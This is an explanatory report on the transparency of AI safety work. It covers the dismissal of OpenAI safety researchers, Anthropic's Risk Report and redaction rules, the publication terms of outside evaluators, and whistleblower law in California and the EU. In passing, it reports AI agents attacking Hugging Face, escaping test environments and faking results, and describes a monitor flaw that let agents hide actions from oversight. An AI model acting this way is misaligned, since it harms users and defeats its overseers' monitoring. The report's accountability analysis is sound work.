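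This tolerance is evidence for OpenAI's claim that it did not dismiss the three for speaking out. If their opinions were the problem, it could have acted months earlier. But a company cannot easily dismiss everyone who signs a letter with more than a thousand names. The signatories also asked for a general change of policy, which did not require them to reveal anything about a particular model. Balesni and Korbak were trying to influence decisions about OpenAI's own model designs and about what outside investigators could see, which a company may resent even if it is comfortable with dissent about general policy.

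### Three resignations

Other researchers resigned before they criticised their employers or the industry. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left and wrote in a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. The same month Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a New York Times essay that she had resigned over the company's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity.

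Someone who has resigned no longer has to fear dismissal and can attract a lot of attention. NPR reported that Coxon's warning reached lawmakers and others outside the field. However, a former employee loses access to new evidence and is normally still bound by a confidentiality agreement. Hitzig could criticise a product decision because it was public, but a researcher worried about an unreleased model would have to be vaguer or break the agreement.

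Coxon's resignation also depended on information from people who were still on staff. He described METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as a turning point, and Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. If current staff stop helping outside investigators, people who resign may have less evidence for their warnings.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

Fear of punishment can keep people quiet even when they are allowed to speak, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In their letter, the three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to work and speak as they had before the dismissals. Korbak later said colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

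The three are well placed to hear this, but they are also parties to the dispute, and the colleagues they describe are anonymous. Two other former employees made similar criticisms. Pamela Mishkin warned staff at AI companies that they could lose their jobs at any moment, and Girish Sastry wrote that OpenAI had a habit of offering vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Their comments are evidence that some former staff distrust the company, but not of how current staff behave. thezvi noticed that nobody at OpenAI had commented on the case. Fear could explain the silence, but employees often avoid discussing a colleague's dismissal for ordinary reasons, including instructions from their employer.

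There are no figures that would show a change, and even a fall in reports after October could partly reflect the loss of three outspoken people.

The claim is nevertheless plausible, mainly because OpenAI did not explain what the three had done wrong. If it had announced that it fired an employee for sending an outsider a description of Astra's architecture, other researchers would know to avoid that and could keep discussing test results with METR under the agreed rules. After a vague accusation, a cautious employee might avoid METR altogether. This could happen whether or not OpenAI treated the three fairly, since their colleagues do not know what happened either.

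OpenAI's assurances are unlikely to remove the fear. Its leaders could endorse the letter's recommendations without giving anything up, and thezvi argues that they would have done so whether or not they meant it. Clear rules on outside contact would be more convincing, especially if employees later reported unwelcome findings under them and kept their jobs.

This matters to the authorities as well as to nonprofits. California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the state is right, investigators may need employees who are willing to talk.

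### New limits on contact with outside evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, the nearest thing to the rules that the three researchers had requested. Six people from Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, are to work inside the company for four months. They may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

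Employees OpenAI has selected for this work have clear permission to talk, which Korbak and Balesni may have lacked for some of their conversations. The arrangement helps other researchers less, and OpenAI could leave out its most persistent critics. Wang said she was worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". That risk is greater if the auditors can meet only employees the company has chosen.

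Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the organisation's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as essential. Apollo could use that right to report that OpenAI had refused a request to interview an employee, though readers would still not know what the employee would have said.

The three former researchers see the programme as a retreat from Altman's September promise to match Anthropic, which had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Balesni says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer, according to thezvi.

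## Rules for publishing evaluation results: system cards, Risk Reports and outside reviewers

People outside an AI company mostly learn about its safety results from documents the company writes. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model family, covering capabilities, known limitations, safety evaluations and some details of training. It also publishes Risk Reports, which assess its models together and give its reasons for continuing to develop and release them.

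Anthropic promises both voluntarily. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers what California's AI law and other regulations require. The rules for Risk Reports are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company can change with its board's approval. It has done so four times since rewriting the policy in February 2026, and some of those changes affect how much outsiders and staff can see.

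### What a Risk Report covers

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and has a coverage date of 15 July, so it does not assess Opus 5, released after that date. Anthropic introduced coverage dates so that staff could write a thorough report without last-minute additions. That is sensible, but readers who want to know about the newest model must rely on its system card.

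A Risk Report has to cover every model the public can use. It also has to cover any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by acting against its developers' intentions in high-stakes work or by automating research. This includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model is significantly riskier than any it has already analysed in public, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days, even if the next Risk Report is not yet due.

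OpenAI promises in its framework to publish evaluation results only for major releases. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5 model. The public might never have learned about that model if Anthropic had followed OpenAI's framework.

For each model, Anthropic reports the evaluations, their results and the safeguards. It also assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It has to admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It also has to describe noteworthy cases since the last report in which it departed from its stated safeguards or missed its safety goals.

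The August report contains some embarrassing admissions. According to the contents list of thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading, which can teach a model to write whatever pleases the grader. The list also includes direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic would probably have left these out if it had wanted the report only as advertising.

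### Internal feedback and dissent

Anthropic usually asks staff and trusted outsiders to comment on a draft Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the internal feedback once the executives have approved the report.

The RSP does not require Anthropic to publish dissenting views. If an analyst comments that a test was too easy to support the report's conclusion, the executives and directors will receive her comment. But the public version can give the executives' conclusion without mentioning the disagreement, so outside readers may assume that the company's experts all agreed.

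In October 2025, as practice for future RSP requirements, Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed whether its models might take harmful actions on their own. The report concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with an internal review by two named employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and an independent review by METR. A named reviewer may be more cautious than an anonymous one, but readers could at least compare the authors' reasoning with their colleagues'. Anthropic could similarly publish a short statement of any serious dissent, which would rarely need to include hazardous details.

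### Redactions and omissions

Anthropic's list of grounds for redacting a Risk Report is not exhaustive, but the company says it aims to keep redactions to a minimum. Since July 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has required it to disclose the existence of each redaction. Anthropic also aims to give a brief justification for each, but warns that many of these justifications will be "very high-level".

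This rule covers passages that Anthropic removes from the report, but Anthropic can also leave evidence out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of the February 2026 Risk Report, mentions non-public evidence that Anthropic did not include. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. Readers could not have learned of the omission from the redactions.

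Staff are another check on redactions. Anthropic has to give the complete report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version hides too much. Before July 2026, it had to give the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some information relevant to its risk assessments was too sensitive to share so widely.

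It would still be hard to mislead the public without some of the 200 noticing. But the RSP does not specify how Anthropic chooses them, and it does not guarantee a copy to the people who ran the tests or objected to the conclusions, who may be the most likely to spot a misleading cut.

### When outside review is mandatory

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. The CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

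A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. There are two ways to cross it:

- The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost.
- AI progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and that progress will keep accelerating.

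In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold merely because progress would have been much slower without AI tools. The threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to detect accelerating progress. Acceleration is an odd test for when outsiders should check a redacted report, though it may be a good way to define the danger.

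The rule also leaves out other dangers. If a model could help people make biological weapons but could not automate AI research, Anthropic could heavily redact its report without having to get an outside review.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill this gap. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they have less reason than the executives to avoid criticism. But they may ask for a private review, from which the public would learn nothing.

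In a mandatory review, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before the reviewers receive it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier, so that the directors and trustees have the reviewers' comments when they read the report.

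Reviewers assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and explain any disagreement. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must not reveal confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but can otherwise publish criticism, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has sought outside reviews more often than the RSP seems to require. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and reviewed the version of 11 February and a later one received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later text, and said it would publish a new review if any further changes materially affected its opinions. This precaution is useful because a company could otherwise obtain a favourable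 review and then change the document.

The reviews can arrive late. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, dates its reviews of two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report to 20 October and 5 November. Anyone who read the report when it came out had to wait about two months or more for METR's opinion of it. By then Anthropic had released another model, Opus 5.5, though METR had evaluated that model before its release, so the public was not relying only on the older report. Reviewing such a long document properly takes time, and a company that wanted the review to influence its decisions would have to share the draft earlier.

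### Late and missing reports

Publication rules are of little use if a company decides that they do not apply to a release. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Google called the release experimental and published a short card some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

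OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if a new model is clearly less capable than one whose risks the company has already reported, although a short note with the results would let readers check that it is. Google's explanation is less convincing, because calling a model experimental doesn't make it harder to misuse.

Anthropic's rules allow similar judgements. Between Risk Reports, the company has to analyse a newly released model's risks only if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed. Outsiders would struggle to challenge that judgement without the test results.

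Companies can also decide whether government experts see a model before release. If a company refuses an outside test, there are no results to redact, so readers have no redaction to notice. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The decision worried people inside the British government and the institute, which had worked with Anthropic before.

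### METR's work at four companies

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies might intentionally cause harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought.

METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report covering all four. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, the companies could approve or refuse the disclosure of non-public evidence but had no editorial control over the public report. METR also stated that, except where it noted otherwise in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

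This arrangement divides control fairly well, because a company can keep information secret and METR can still say that the information matters. It would work less well if a company withheld the only evidence for a serious finding. Readers would then have to take METR's word for it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had more control over METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt spent a total of six days at the company. OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack, so METR could describe what the agents had done but not judge how well the company had responded.

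OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. After METR asked questions about the data and pointed out that it was incomplete, the company invited the team back twice and provided a fuller set of transcripts. This supports METR's view that OpenAI was forthcoming, although METR still depended on OpenAI for the records.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty quotes to protect its intellectual property, and METR replaced some of the others with marked paraphrases. METR wrote at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else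 important to the report's conclusions.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. Authors often make such changes after good criticism, and METR stood by its conclusions. But METR acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions.

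METR did not take payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth about $400,000. It also raised around $71 million in other funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it probably depends on OpenAI more for access than for money. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its language even if the company cannot veto what it writes.

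### The test of OpenAI's monitoring system

METR and Redwood accepted stricter publication terms for another project at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to look for flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and did not let them take their work devices out of the building.

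In a pilot review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system, two outside organisations found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two organisations could not independently disclose those redactions. METR did say that OpenAI had redacted some findings, Hindustan Times reported.

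OpenAI had a good reason to keep details of the flaws secret while they were unpatched, because attackers could have used a full description to exploit them. It later said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Once a flaw is fixed, the company has much less reason to hide what kind of flaw it was or how long it existed. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

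Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a planned six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception. It also sets out what Transluce expects to publish and the conditions its staff will work under.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it chose to let outsiders see the information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

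Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, including customer data, communications protected by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information it had to remove and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

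Most of Anthropic's evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a three-level system. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level.

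Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. However, a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss the inspectors. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, so the company could presumably refuse to renew the agreement after a damaging report.

The companies' powers over publication differ as follows:

| Assessment | What the company can block or remove | What the evaluator can say about removals |
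|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February–March 2026 | Non-public evidence | Whether important information is missing |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether important information is missing |
| Monitoring test at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Sensitive information, with only a broad summary made public | Evaluators cannot independently disclose the redactions |
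| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Narrow categories, including customer data, privileged communications and architecture details | What kind of information is missing and whether the removal was justified |
| Narrow reviews at Anthropic, such as SecureBio's | The whole publication | Depends on Anthropic's permission to publish |

### Standards for reporting a result

A right to publish helps readers only if the published report contains enough detail to assess the result. When METR reviews a claim in a Risk Report, it considers whether the company has explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. A reviewer can therefore accept a conclusion while criticising the evidence for it, or find a report clear and still disagree. In its RSP, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to cover much the same points, but it calls its external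 reviews an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for them.

These criteria help readers judge an argument, but they do not cover how to report a test. For the invented model that broke into 31 of 40 simulated networks, a useful report would give the warning level of 25 and whether the company had set it before the test. It would also give the version of the model tested, the number of attempts allowed, and whether the model refused any tasks. It would describe how well defended the networks were, since that was the most likely subject of dispute. The company could publish most of these details without helping an attacker.

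A company could truthfully publish every result and still mislead readers if it reported only the score, as a percentage. It could also change the test between models, so that a lower score looked like an improvement in safety. A common standard would make both practices easier to spot, especially if companies had to explain each item they left out.

METR has made more detailed proposals for handling incidents such as agents escaping from a test environment. It wants companies to track these incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions,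 broke out of test environments or faked results. The Hugging Face attack was therefore not an isolated case, but METR's list can't show how often such incidents happen, because outsiders don't know how many the companies have not disclosed.

### Withholding hazardous details

Some results are too dangerous to publish in full. If a model designs a working biological weapon in a test, the design should stay secret permanently, because nobody can fix people's vulnerability to it the way OpenAI patched its monitoring system. Even a list of the steps the model got wrong could help someone correct them.

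Sharing such material with evaluators also carries risks. AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors, and hackers also target outside organisations. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the material on their own premises, as OpenAI did in the monitoring test, without restricting what evaluators may say about it afterwards.

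Trade secrets need different treatment. OpenAI limited quotations from its agents' reasoning to protect intellectual property, and a competitor might learn something from the original text. METR's paraphrases still let readers follow what the agents were doing. But if the exact wording were the main evidence that a model meant to deceive someone, a paraphrase would be a poor substitute.

Anthropic could make its redactions easier to judge by stating which reason applies to each one. If the justification is very general, readers might not know whether a redaction covers instructions for a weapon or the cost of training a model. An evaluator who had read the redacted passage could then say whether the stated reason was accurate, without revealing the contents. METR is free to do this at Anthropic, but it was not when it tested OpenAI's monitoring system.

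## Legal protection and publication duties in California, the European Union and elsewhere

California and the European Union now protect some people who report dangers at AI companies, and both have rules on which safety results developers disclose. A company can rewrite its own reporting policy or decline to renew an evaluator's access, but it can't change these laws. An employee with a good claim under one system might have none under the other.

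### Protected reports under California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

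SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include losing control of a model, causing death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities should qualify. An economist or product engineer who comes across a worrying result probably does not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

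A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53's rules on transparency.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

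- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model's power to persuade, which Iskander Haykel gave as an example of an unusual risk, is not on the list.

Under SB 53, the employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can do this in any order, so she can go to the attorney general first. The developer may not retaliate against her or use a contract to prevent the report, so her confidentiality agreement should not stop her from giving the attorney general her test records.

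Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. Directors should therefore hear about a qualifying concern even if a compliance office decides not to escalate it.

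A covered employee can use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who sincerely but carelessly misread a test could use the channel and still lose a retaliation case if the company identified her and punished her for the report.

### Remedies for retaliation

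An employee who sues must show that her protected report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company, which holds most of the records, must then meet the demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

The rule could make a large difference in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, because a general statement that they had mishandled sensitive information would not be enough in court. But the researchers would first have to show that they had made protected reports. Mikita Balesni's proposal concerned model designs that could become dangerous across the industry, and a court might not count this as a specific and substantial danger from OpenAI's activities.

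A court can grant temporary relief before the case ends if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law. It must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding. It can also award reasonable attorney's fees to an employee who wins. SB 53 does not provide payments for reporting, unlike the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme.

### What developers must publish in California

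A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers, among other things, its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The developer must also comply with its framework, so an employee who reports that a team skipped a promised test may be reporting a violation of the law. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a document to meet their legal duties that is separate from their voluntary ones, and breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary document might not break the law.

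A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain all the required information.

SB 53's publication rule should reduce late reports, such as the one Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would also be easier to check, because the law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, not by comparison with rivals. However, the law requires only summaries and sets no standard for reporting a test. A company might comply by reporting that a model scored below its warning level, without saying how hard the test was.

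Companies do not have to publish reports on models they use only internally. Large developers instead assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office keeps the summaries confidential. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

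A developer may redact what it publishes only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the character of each redaction and justify it. A developer may not redact information just to avoid embarrassment, but readers may have trouble telling whether a claimed trade secret is real.

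SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaking these publication rules.

### Two evaluators in California

Suppose an evaluator has watched a model break into 31 of 40 simulated networks and thinks its release could lead to attacks that shut down hospitals. She does not need to find a broken rule to be legally protected, but the score alone might not show a specific and substantial danger. Her case would be stronger if she knew that real hospitals had defences similar to those in the simulation, and that testers had easily bypassed the safeguards planned for the release.

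She would also have to expect the model to act without meaningful human supervision. If she fears that a criminal gang will direct the model's attacks step by step, the danger may fall outside the definition, no matter how many people the gang could hurt.

A colleague complains that the company's system card for another model is misleading. The card reports that the model broke into 19 of 40 networks, below the warning level of 25, but leaves out that the networks were much better defended than most real ones. He needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but he does not have to fear an imminent catastrophe.

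The researcher has a strong case if a manager deleted a sentence about the networks after the testers had insisted on including it. But if several experts had considered the problem and honestly concluded that the networks were realistic, the exemption for reasonable statements would probably apply, and a researcher who knew about their discussion would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. He does not have to prove a violation, so SB 53 could still protect him if the attorney general investigated and found none.

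Both evaluators would lose the protection of SB 53 if they posted the results online instead of reporting them to someone on its list.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum protections for people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the directive to infringements of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). This protection began on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), although the directive already covered some reports about matters such as product safety or privacy.

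The directive covers far more people than SB 53 does. It protects employees in any role, self-employed people, shareholders, directors, trainees, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. Former staff and job applicants can also qualify, and the directive protects colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation because of a report.

The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach, but there is no threshold of 50 casualties. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules, and a reasonable suspicion about a breach that is very likely to happen is enough. The report still has to relate to some rule, so an evaluator who believed that a model was dangerous but that the company had done everything the AI Act required would have little to report.

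Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up, and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. People can also report directly to an authority. National law determines whether companies must accept anonymous reports, but the directive still protects someone who reports anonymously and is later identified.

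The directive's chapter on *Public Disclosures* sometimes protects a person who publishes the information. She can qualify by first reporting to an authority, with or without an earlier internal report, if the authority takes no appropriate action in time. It normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. She can publish without waiting if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if going to an authority would expose her to retaliation.

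These conditions specify when the normal process has failed, which the Right to Warn letter left open. However, the authority has three months to reply, and in that time a company could release a model and start work on its successor.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, which opened a whistleblowing channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report anonymously in any EU language and attach supporting documents. The AI Office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the reporter is.

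The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the person within 14 working days whether it can handle the case, according to Pingen. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a developer to reduce risks, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

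An evaluator in San Francisco might be able to report to the AI Office but still have trouble using EU protection if her employer dismissed her. The directive works through the employment and other laws of EU member states, and she would probably have to sue under US law.

### Publication and non-retaliation in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, the large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

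Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write a Model Report on the risks of each model it covers. Their duties differ from California's in several ways:

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding law | Voluntary commitments |
| Public documents | Framework and transparency report | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
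| Documents for authorities | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Complete Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Permitted removals from public versions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Material that would weaken safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information |
| Explanation of removals | Required as far as secrecy allows | None specified |
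| First report of a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The Code requires companies to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. A company may remove material from the AI Office's copy of a Model Report only if national security law requires it, so it cannot withhold a test result from the regulator as a trade secret. It may give the public only a high-level description, and need not publish even that if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

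The two systems also have different rules for reporting incidents. The Code requires a company to report a serious cyberattack by a model within five days of learning that the model was involved. In California, an attack that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage might not count as a critical safety incident unless the model had also deceived its developer. A company could therefore have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face to the EU but not to California.

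The Code's provisions on retaliation are surprisingly weak. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Code gives examples of its signs, such as staff being able to challenge decisions about systemic risk, anonymous surveys showing that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company not retaliating against people who give authorities information about such risks. Because these are examples, a company could argue that it met the commitment in other ways. The wording is still useful because it covers risks as well as breaches, and a regulator could ask a signatory for survey results that outsiders have never seen.

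### The same evaluators in Europe

The evaluator who fears attacks on hospitals would have to connect the danger to a duty under the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a model whose safeguards testers had easily bypassed could be a breach. She could report it to the AI Office without showing that the attacks would hurt more than 50 people. If the release was days away and she reasonably expected irreversible damage, she might also be able to go public immediately.

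The Code also gives some support to her colleague, who objects to the system card. Under the Code, tests should be a reasonable guide to how a model behaves outside the test, and it suggests that companies document how the test environment differs from the real world. If the Model Report omitted the networks' unusually strong defences, he could tell the AI Office that it was incomplete. Because the Code is voluntary, falling short of it would not prove a breach of the AI Act, but it would help him explain why he suspected one.

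The researcher's position is weaker if the AI Office received the full details and only the public summary was misleading. He could report the summary and wait, but he would struggle to call it an emergency, so publishing his criticism immediately would be risky.

### Pending laws and enforcement so far

The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees nationwide. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists the bill as still in committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill in support of it.

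The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report legal violations or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would also cover independent contractors, and whistleblowers would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, as Luskin explained in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. An employee could complain to the Department of Labor and sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, according to Congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

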